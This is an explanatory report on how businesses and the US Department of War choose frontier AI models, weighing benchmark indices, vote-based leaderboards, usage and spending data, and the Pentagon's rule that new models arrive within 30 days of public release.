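# Benchmark-driven AI procurement and the pressure for rapid frontier model releases

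## How organisations buy frontier AI and what leaderboards tell them

AI procurement is the process by which companies and public bodies choose and pay for AI systems. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make them and release new ones several times a year. Buyers can compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and leaderboards, which rank models publicly by benchmark scores or users' votes. If contracts go to the vendor whose model ranks highest or came out most recently, a developer that tests a model for an extra month before release may lose business.

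### Four routes to a model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe the market for AI models as a supply chain. Developers train the models, cloud and computing companies run them for customers, and routing services offer many models through a single API. Customers can buy from any of these, or buy finished software with a model built in. Citing the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, the economists put business spending on model APIs at $8.4 billion by mid-2025, up from $3.5 billion at the start of the year.

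The most direct way to buy a model is through the developer's own application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The customer pays by the token, the unit of text vendors use to measure usage. The customer's own engineers choose the model, because they write its name into their code. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each version of a model is fixed and has its own name, so a release changes nothing for existing customers until somebody edits the code. OpenAI also offers the name "chat-latest", which it pointed at newer models in August, October and November 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but it recommends other names for serious use.

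A model's behaviour can change even if its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that updates to the systems around a model, such as its safety classifiers, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Customers can't keep using the same model indefinitely, either. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. Claude Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025 and retired exactly a year later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. In practice, it gave GPT-4.1 customers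 three months, announcing in October 2026 that the model would shut down in January 2027. Anthropic says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Customers who ignore a new release are therefore still affected by it eventually, when the version they use is retired.

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell the same models alongside storage and computing. The provider decides which models to carry and, often, when to drop them. The customer picks from those models and may also choose how upgrades happen. Microsoft's *Working with models* lists three settings for ordinary deployments on Azure: move to a new default version within two weeks of the change, move only when the current version retires, or never move, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. A customer who doesn't choose a setting gets the second. Microsoft promises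 at least two weeks' notice before the default version changes, according to its *Model versions*.

Other cloud providers set their own retirement schedules. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* provides six months' notice in most cases and 45 days in the rest. The *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, gives 14 days. Even within Google Cloud, the same Claude model can have different retirement dates in the version Anthropic manages and the version Google manages.

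Customers can switch models most easily through a routing service. OpenRouter, the largest, gives customers access to hundreds of models through one connection and charges a 5.5% fee when they buy credit. Customers name a model and can also name fallbacks. If several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can pick the host by price or speed. Demirer and colleagues argue that such services make switching easier. A newly released model can probably win customers faster here than anywhere else, since trying it may require changing only one line of code.

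Buyers of finished software may never choose a model. OpenAI began adding GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paid ChatGPT plans on 9 July 2026, the day it released the model, though it said access in a managed workspace could depend on the administrator's settings. Sometimes the software company leaves upgrading to its customers. Make, which sells tools for automating office tasks, told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two retiring Claude models would fail unless they selected a replacement.

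Sometimes the customer does not know which version of a model is running. In a forum post, *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a user of the coding platform Replit asked whether the product used a fixed version of the model or a name whose underlying version could change, because their project plan depended on the answer. One post is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But when an organisation buys AI as part of a software product, any attention to leaderboards has to come from the software company, and the organisation gets the model that company chooses.

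### Indices built from benchmarks

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the most heavily weighted evaluations include 91 tasks drawn from simulated business projects, 132 changes to open-source software, and 3,000 factual questions on which models also lose credit for making things up. AI models do some of the grading, including panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that judge the business projects. Using a panel is meant to limit any one model's bias towards its own family.

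The index mainly tests models on English text. Artificial Analysis measures speech and other languages separately, and it runs legal and medical tests that do not count towards the headline score. A hospital or law firm would learn more from the separate indices for professions in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*. The score does not include price, and none of the nine evaluations tests how well a model resists misuse or attack.

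Averaged scores also don't show how consistent a model is. Artificial Analysis generally measures the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over any repeats. A model that always solves the same 80% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that solves every task 80% of the time, although the difference would matter a lot to a company automating its invoices.

Artificial Analysis also changes the index often, releasing nine versions between January and November 2026. It added GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks, in January and removed it in October along with three other components. Frequent replacement keeps the index useful as old tests become too easy for models, but it is awkward for procurement. An agency that wrote "top five on the index" into a tender in the summer would be applying a different test by November.

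The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, handles this turnover differently. It combines scores from many benchmarks (41, in Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale on which models can be compared even if they took different tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates by the formula:

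expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have an estimated difficulty of about 145, but their slopes differ, so a model at 150 on the index should get 59% on the first and 72% on the second. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, so a strong result on a hard benchmark raises a model's index score more than the same result on an easy one. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google DeepMind funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers collaborated on it, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

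Unlike a bare ranking, the index comes with a margin of error, and at the top the margins are wide. Among models released by the end of July 2026, Epoch AI put these four highest:

| Model | Developer | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

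First and fourth place are 1.4 points apart, while each score's interval spans about six points. The best score had been climbing by 14 points a year, so the gap amounts to about five weeks of progress. Both companies have since released newer models, but gaps this small are still a problem for anyone who treats first place as a fact about quality. The overlapping intervals mean that a buyer should not pay much for the difference, although they do not prove that the models are equal.

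Epoch AI acknowledges other limits. A specialised model can score low overall but excel in its own field. Developers may report only their flattering results, which Epoch AI counters with its own tests and scores from independent leaderboards. Developers may also tune models to particular benchmarks, in which case the index overstates what those models can do.

Benchmark scores can be merged into one number because results on different benchmarks rise and fall together, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, instead scores each model on four separate abilities, partly because some tasks that people find trivial are hard for AI. A buyer with one narrow job in mind has good reason to prefer separate scores.

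### Rankings built from votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, rates models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before seeing their names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Under this method, the chance that one model's answer beats another's depends only on the difference between their ratings. It follows the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, but each model is compared with a rival model instead of a benchmark.

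Arena measures visitors' preferences on whatever they happen to ask. This has an advantage over a fixed exam, because the questions are always fresh and come from people who wanted an answer. But a visitor may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, and the voters are volunteers, not a sample of any company's staff or customers. Arena's separate leaderboards for uses such as web development and search help a little.

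The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* require at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a rank. They also let developers test several unreleased variants under code names and see the results privately before choosing which to launch, which can distort the ranking. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the labs whose models it ranks.

### Why a public rank carries weight

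George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars gave economists their standard account of markets in which buyers cannot see quality. The seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then withdraw, and the average quality falls. Such markets come to depend on signals that the seller of a bad car cannot easily provide, such as a warranty or an independent inspector's report.

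A buyer can get many answers from an AI model for a few dollars, but a short trial reveals little about how the model will behave over thousands of tasks. A serious in-house test requires realistic work, people to grade it, and a repeat whenever a new candidate appears, which is often. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of distinct models available rose from about 250 to about 650 during 2025. A leaderboard is free to read and comes from somebody other than the seller. It also gives a purchasing manager something to point to if the choice goes badly, which may matter more to buyers than they acknowledge in most tenders.

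A leaderboard rank is a useful signal of quality only as long as it is hard to earn without that quality. Once sales depend on rank, vendors have reason to improve what the leaderboard measures and neglect the rest. Epoch AI describes a version of this problem in which developers focus on fields such as coding and pass over many others of great economic value.

### From purchasing to testing time

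These incentives suggest that purchasing decisions can affect safety testing. Buyers reward vendors for high rankings and new models, so vendors release sooner and tune their models to benchmarks. Tighter schedules leave less time for pre-deployment testing, which checks a model's abilities, safety and security before customers can use it.

Each link can fail separately. Buyers may admire a leaderboard but still choose on price or stay with their current cloud provider, so their survey answers may not match their spending. Vendors may hurry for reasons unrelated to procurement, such as competition for consumers, investors or staff, in which case better purchasing rules would barely slow them. LMArena has told its users that their preferences already affect how labs train models and which ones they release. That gives some support to the second link, but LMArena sells evaluations to those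 labs, and its claim is about user votes rather than purchasing contracts. The third link is also uncertain, because a developer that releases more often can still protect its testing time by starting tests on unfinished versions or by making each release a smaller step that needs less checking.

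## Whether buyers really choose by rank and newness

Businesses adopt new models quickly, but mostly newer versions from the vendor they already use. They buy the highest-ranked model less often, especially when it costs more than its rivals. Surveys suggest stronger demand for frontier models than usage and spending records do, because the records show how much work goes to cheaper models. Much of the evidence comes from investors in AI developers or from developers themselves.

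### What buyers say

Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies that were building AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, 11% had switched vendor, and 23% had done neither. Within a month of Claude 4's release in May 2025, 45% of Anthropic's users were using Claude Sonnet 4, while the share using Claude Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%.

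Menlo concluded that companies change models for performance, not price. It reasoned that builders could save money by staying on older models as prices fell, sometimes tenfold, but moved to the best new one instead. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. Some of these upgrades may also have been forced, since vendors retire old versions.

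Larger companies gave a similar account six months later. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reported on a survey for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It covered 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Among Anthropic's customers, 75% had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 in production, the newest models in those two lines. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production, often because the older models they had adopted early still worked "well enough". Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, but this comparison does not favor OpenAI.

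A company counts towards the 75% if it runs one of those models anywhere in production, so it could use Claude Opus 4.5 for one team of programmers and a much older model for everything else. Andreessen Horowitz also did not choose its respondents at random, and warns that they may be more advanced in their use of AI than most companies.

In the same survey, 65% of companies said they preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. This answer concerned finished applications, a market Microsoft leads, rather than models. Still, a company that chooses Microsoft's assistant because it already has a Microsoft contract isn't choosing by leaderboard, even if the underlying model ranks highly.

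Buyers' stated motives have also changed from survey to survey. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Menlo's 2024 survey of organisations' reasons for moving to a new model. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. Only five points separate first from last, so the order means little. "Security and safety" could also cover anything from protecting customer data to preventing harmful answers. Although this was the most common stated motive, Menlo explained Anthropic's gains by saying that some companies left GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art.

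By 2026, companies that build AI products put reliability and accuracy first and cost second, according to ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI*, a survey by another investor. Neither priority is quite the same as wanting the top-ranked model. A buyer could look up accuracy on a public benchmark but would have to test reliability on its own work.

### What customers use

Surveys and payment records can give very different estimates of how many companies use AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compared a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, with payment records from the finance company Ramp, in which 55.9% of American businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The gap could arise without anyone exaggerating, because McKinsey surveyed people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue,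 and an organisation can use AI without paying for it separately. Still, the gap is a reason to check claims about model choice against usage.

Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng studied the market for model APIs. They compared OpenRouter's public figures on how many tokens customers used with each model against the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They also analysed firm-level records from Microsoft Azure for July 2023 to June 2025. Their December 2025 paper replaces a preliminary analysis that Fradkin published earlier that year. Three of the four economists work for Amazon or Microsoft, which both sell access to models.

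Customers on OpenRouter moved to new models quickly in 2025. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of the platform at some point during the year.

However, the popular new models were usually not the highest-scoring ones. The best model available in December scored above 0.7 on the index, but models scoring about 0.6 or less processed 90% of tokens. The median score, weighted by tokens, was 0.44, up from 0.3 in January. Customers kept moving to better models, though most stayed well behind the leaders. The economists found that demand on Azure was not concentrated on frontier models either.

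OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Many are start-ups, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens, which should push the average towards strong models. But OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that send all their work straight to Anthropic or OpenAI, and those companies may be the most eager buyers of frontier models. The economists also caution that the index has no natural unit, so a step from 0.6 to 0.7 might matter more or less to a user than one from 0.3 to 0.4.

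The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found a starker result in newer figures from the same platform in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*. He counted a model as near the state of the art if it scored within 10% of that week's best on the Artificial Analysis index. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 84% of the tokens in the sample went to models outside that range. The share going to models within it fell slightly, from 17.5% in the first 13 weeks to 14.6% in the last 13.

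A later snapshot, from the week of 10 August 2026, suggests why. Six models carried 80% of the sampled tokens. On average they scored 77% as high as the best model available, at a blended price of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. The main bias in these figures, as Tunguz states, is that they leave out traffic on the developers' own services, where much of the frontier use takes place. The sample also covers only the models in OpenRouter's weekly list of the most used, so it could miss an expensive model with modest traffic. The 84% is therefore best read as a figure for OpenRouter alone, and is probably an overestimate for the market as a whole.

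### What businesses paid for in 2026

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see what its customers spend with each AI vendor. It also tracks which models are used by a smaller group of customers, which leans towards technology companies. The release of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 was a useful test because the model led the rankings and cost more than any other model on the market.

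Few businesses used it much. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put Claude Fable 5 at 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI tokens and 23% of spending. Ramp put the price of Claude Fable 5 at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Tunguz's price for it is higher, presumably because the two averaged different kinds of token.)

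These shares also show that each token of Claude Fable 5 cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. OpenAI's customers paid slightly less per token for GPT-5.6 Sol than they paid on average for OpenAI's other models. A top model that costs no more than the alternatives can spread quickly even among buyers who care mostly about price.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, took the launch as evidence of a limit on what businesses will pay for performance. That may go too far, because one month is a short time for a large company to test and approve a model. By the end of July, Anthropic's customers could also buy Claude Opus 5, which scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. Businesses that chose Opus 5 were still buying a frontier model and were only declining to pay extra for the top-scoring one.

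Ramp's next monthly letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), measured top models more broadly. It reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable lines and OpenAI's Sol line together had 45% of tokens in September, down from a peak of 53% in August but still above their share at the start of July. Cheaper lines, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, accounted for most of the growth in volume. Some businesses told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to limit the use of frontier models, because standard models performed well and cost less. At those companies, a manager's choice of default could shift more work between models than leaderboard rankings did, even if the manager had never compared benchmark scores.

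Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the top lines, now including OpenAI's Astra, took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. If September's token and spending figures cover similar customers, a frontier token cost about two and a half times as much as any other. Frontier models can therefore earn most of the revenue while handling less than half of the tokens.

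A developer whose best model accounts for a minority of the tokens but most of the revenue still has a strong commercial reason to keep that model competitive. Token share alone would therefore understate the reward for reaching the frontier.

In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar used the company's own records to study business customers' use of ChatGPT between April and November 2026, a period that included the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for frontier models and 1.4-fold overall, so the frontier share of requests grew about two and a half times. OpenAI benefits from the impression that demand for its best models is strong, but the increase is large.

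It is harder to say how much of that increase reflects a purchasing decision. An employee whose company already pays for ChatGPT can pick the new model from a menu without a new contract. The choice may also cost the company nothing extra, whereas API customers pay for every token. That could help explain why frontier use kept climbing in ChatGPT while Ramp's customers were setting limits.

Mokski and Sarkar also tested whether benchmark gains predict use, which few others have done. They used GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks, to check whether frontier use grew most in departments whose kind of work had seen the largest gains from GPT-5.6. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The benchmark could therefore account for about 12% of the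 variation between departments, which is the square of the correlation. With only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, roughly one time in seven. The result is weak evidence that usage follows ability. It also doesn't show whether rank matters, since a department could respond to a better model without knowing or caring how it ranked against Claude.

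The estimates in this table differ partly because they define the frontier differently.

| Source | Period | What counts as frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | Running one of the vendor's newest models anywhere in production | 75% of Anthropic customers, 46% of OpenAI customers |
| Tunguz | November 2025 to May 2026 | Scoring within 10% of the week's best model | 16% of sampled OpenRouter tokens |
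| Ramp | September 2026 | Belonging to the Opus, Fable or Sol lines | 45% of tokens |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | Belonging to the Opus, Fable, Sol or Astra lines | 69.5% of spending |

### Programmers and everyone else

Much of the disagreement disappears when the work is divided by type. Demirer and colleagues calculated the average index score of the models used for each purpose on OpenRouter in November and early December 2025. Programming had the highest average at 0.51, followed by science at 0.47. Trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32.

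A programmer can often see the benefit of a better model within the hour by running the code it writes. On OpenRouter, the leading model for programming changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Translation customers have less to gain from a better model because cheap models already translate ordinary text well. They paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens, while customers working on search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid $1.40.

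Legal users adopted new models quickly, as programmers did, yet paid only $0.16 per million prompt tokens, so they don't fit neatly into either a group that buys frontier models or one that looks for low prices. Programmers did not always buy the strongest model either. In August 2025, many adopted Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI sold as a fast and cheap alternative to existing coding models, and it ended Anthropic's lead in programming.

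Coding also dominates spending, which may be why surveys of technical staff suggest such strong demand for frontier models. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026. But customer support teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects these teams to prefer faster and cheaper models, since a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries rarely needs the best model. If most future growth comes from similar work, the typical purchase will move further from the top of the rankings.

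In June 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities described the same division as a "bifurcation" between frontier AI, bought by a few technology-heavy firms that can afford it, and everyday AI for the rest (Fortune, 2026). The high spending of those few firms matters for buyers' leverage over vendors, but it also means that most of the money can go to frontier AI even if most businesses buy everyday AI.

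A single company can fall on both sides of this division. ICONIQ reports that many companies in its network send most of their work to smaller or specially adapted models and only the hardest tasks to a frontier model. Such a company would truthfully tell Andreessen Horowitz that it had the latest Claude model in production, even though most of its tokens would fall among Tunguz's 84%.

### Newest, highest ranked and best for the job

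Surveys tend to group together buyers who want the newest model, buyers who want the model with the highest public rank, and buyers who want the model that does best on their own work. Menlo's finding about "performance" could describe any of these buyers, and so could Andreessen Horowitz's figures on the latest models. Neither firm reports asking buyers whether they had consulted a leaderboard.

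Menlo's best-known example is mostly evidence about newness. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 alongside the more powerful Claude Opus 4. The Anthropic customers who moved to Sonnet 4 within a month were upgrading to the latest version of a mid-priced line. If they had been choosing by rank alone, more of them should have chosen Opus 4.

When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, it was fast and cheap but not a frontier model. It still became one of the most used models on OpenRouter, apparently without taking much traffic from the other leading models. Demirer and colleagues think it expanded the market instead. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, had the top score but sold slowly. Comparing the two suggests that price can matter more than rank, though they competed in very different markets more than a year apart.

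Other usage patterns suggest that some buyers choose the best model for a particular job. No model led in every category on OpenRouter, and models with similar index scores led in different ones. Many customers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived with better benchmark scores. The economists take this as a sign that models differ in ways public benchmarks miss. Some of those customers may have tested both and preferred the older one, while others may not have got round to changing a line of code, but the two groups look the same in usage records.

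Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to reconcile with the idea that buyers choose by score. In Demirer and colleagues' data, they cost about 87% less than closed models with the same index score and similar features. If buyers chose only by score and price, open-source models should have much of the market, but they had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the firm's latest annual market report, they account for 19% of business usage and 4% of spending. Customers evidently pay for something besides the score, perhaps a familiar brand, better support, confidence about privacy, or abilities the index doesn't measure.

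According to Menlo's 2026 figures, the frontier labs' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, which Menlo summarises as "money follows capability". But the frontier labs also sell cheap models, so a company that buys OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for its help desk adds to that 69% without buying a frontier model. The figure shows that businesses increasingly buy from a few well-known developers, which could reflect brand or convenience as easily as rank.

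Newness is therefore the best supported of the three. Buyers adopt new versions quickly, though partly because of convenience and forced upgrades. Good evidence shows that buyers match models to tasks, but there is little evidence that they follow public rank for its own sake. Private companies seldom seem to make newness a formal requirement, unlike the Pentagon, which asks for new models within 30 days.

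### How vendors gain share when few customers switch

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost one-for-one as use of the new model grew. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily tokens for about 20 days on either side of the launch, and found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7. Other events in the same weeks could have affected the results, but the finding is consistent with Menlo's survey, where upgrades within a vendor outnumbered switches between vendors by six to one.

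A new release may still win a vendor more than this suggests, because market shares have changed substantially. Menlo estimates that between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55%, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

Growth in spending can reconcile the two. Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion over the same year, so about four fifths of the 2026 money was new. A vendor can gain a lot of share by attracting new projects, even if no customer leaves a rival. Most buyers can also try another vendor without leaving their current one. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 81% of companies were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

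Azure's records seem to contradict this, but they don't cover what firms used on other clouds. More than half of the firms on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage into one. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models during the period studied, and only OpenAI's were widely used there. A firm using GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would therefore have appeared to use only one model. The figures are better evidence that customers concentrate on one model within a cloud provider than that they avoid rival vendors.

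Investors and economists disagree about how hard it is to move established work to another model. Wang and colleagues write that switching costs are rising, which would help the vendor a buyer chose first. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian calls switching costs minimal, but he was comparing coding assistants, which a programmer can swap in an afternoon. A bank that has spent months adjusting its instructions and checks to one model would have much more to redo.

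Loyalty to any one model is low in either case. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, estimates that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their users after five months, while an ordinary software company keeps roughly 90% of its customers. Many of the departing users probably moved to the same vendor's next model, as Claude's did. A new release therefore gives a vendor's existing customers something to upgrade to and helps the vendor compete for projects that don't yet have a model. A late release would hurt more in the competition for those projects, since customers already using an older model can usually wait a few weeks.

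## The Pentagon's rule that new models arrive within 30 days

The US Department of War (2026) has made a formal purchasing rule out of a preference that most companies reveal only through their usage. In the department's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a delivery schedule that would let the military deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for buying models in future. (President Trump gave the Department of Defense its new name by executive order in 2025, although only Congress can change the legal name.)

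### What the memorandum orders

The rule is one paragraph, headed "AI Model Parity". In it, Hegseth writes that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", and tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's shared AI services, to arrange deliveries.

The office must set up a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so a vendor whose model arrives on day 45 is not automatically in breach. The memorandum assigns the 30-day criterion no specific weight, so vendors can't tell how much a late delivery would count against them. Another primary criterion is "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. Hegseth wanted benchmarks for it within 90 days, a deadline that a critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called unrealistic.

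The memorandum doesn't define "latest" or "deployed". A vendor's latest model may be a cheap one, and "deployed" could mean available to a few hundred testers or to all three million personnel.

Elsewhere Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he doesn't estimate either risk. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, though in a government memorandum it could also mean agreement among offices.

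His instruction on testing is also ambiguous. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes data sharing, security authorisations, and "test and evaluation and certification". Taken literally, this means removing whatever delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of those policies. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements that do not come from statute, so it could shorten the department's own test procedures but not tests that Congress requires.

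### What the rule rewards

The 30 days begin at public release, so a vendor gains nothing under the rule as written by releasing a model sooner. The rule rewards vendors for giving the military access soon after the public.

Suppose one vendor releases a model every year and delivers the military version 20 days later, while another releases every 60 days and takes 40 days to deliver. Only the first vendor meets the 30-day deadline, but its model will be more than a year old by the time the military gets a replacement, while the second vendor's will never be more than 100 days old. Critics who expect the rule to favour vendors that update often are therefore relying more on its purpose than on its wording. An official who shares Hegseth's dislike of old models might well prefer the second vendor. But frequent releases make the deadline more expensive to meet, since each one needs its own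 delivery.

A vendor could meet the deadline by preparing the military version before the public release. That might take engineers away from pre-deployment testing, or it might give government testers an earlier look at the model. A vendor could also delay the public release until the military version was ready, although few would keep their other customers waiting for one buyer. There is no public evidence that any developer has moved a release date because of the rule.

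A vendor could also make its military service almost identical to its commercial one. In Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said Google separates government work by software instead of putting it in separate data centres. Dahut said this lets Google get new products accredited faster than its competitors do. Dahut was promoting Google's cloud, but the reasoning is plausible. If it is right, the rule may favour vendors as much for how they built their data centres as for their models.

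The memorandum contains another incentive that could matter more than the 30-day deadline. Hegseth says future resource decisions should rest mainly on how much people use each AI system and what it does for their missions. Where staff can choose among several vendors' models, a better version could attract users, and then funding, even if it arrived a few days late.

### Fitting a deployment into 30 days

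Before software can handle the department's data, an official must authorise it to operate. Sensitive unclassified work requires a cloud environment that meets the Impact Level 5 security standard. A former defence official described the preparation as "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

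Much of this work is slow only the first time, because a vendor that already has an approved environment can put a new model into it. The 30-day target is therefore much easier to meet for upgrades than for first deployments, which gives an advantage to vendors the department already uses.

The new model then has to be integrated with the software and data that people use alongside it. A source close to Palantir, which builds military software, told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but the magazine found that reworking everything built around the old one is harder. By April 2026, personnel had created more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI tools. An agent that filled in forms correctly with one model might not do so with its successor, so someone would have to check its work after the change.

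Evaluation is the easiest step to shorten, because a model can go live without it. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that Impact Level 5 approval covers the environment and the information in it, not whether a model is accurate or suits a particular task. The department also has few ready-made tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that only about 2% of benchmarking studies of language models dealt with defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biosecurity.

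Some evaluation fits easily into a month. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 representative attempts without a failure. Computers can run that many in a day. But if the task is drafting logistics plans, experienced officers have to judge the results, and few units could spare them to grade 3,000 plans in a few weeks.

Rollout adds training and usually a trial period. Teams can save time by overlapping steps, such as evaluating the commercial model while engineers build the military environment. But the military versions of Gemini and ChatGPT have extra security functions, so teams would need to repeat some tests on the finished product.

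### The case for speed

Past delays are the best justification for the rule. Microsoft took 18 months to offer GPT-4 in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). With the same delay today, a buyer could receive a model six months after its developer had withdrawn it, because models such as Claude Opus 4.1 last only a year.

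Access to commercial models has been popular. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly through models built in-house. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil by September 2026. But the portal opened a month before the memorandum and passed a million users within its first month, so most of the benefit may have come from having any good commercial model rather than from getting each new one quickly.

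Supporters also point to China. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief warned that a rival could cancel out a three-month lead in model performance by putting AI to military use faster. This is a good argument for fielding AI quickly but a weaker one for the 30-day rule, because the analyst argued that once models are "good enough", data, integration and willingness to use them matter more than quality. A military that believed this might keep a good model for a year and spend the time connecting it to its systems.

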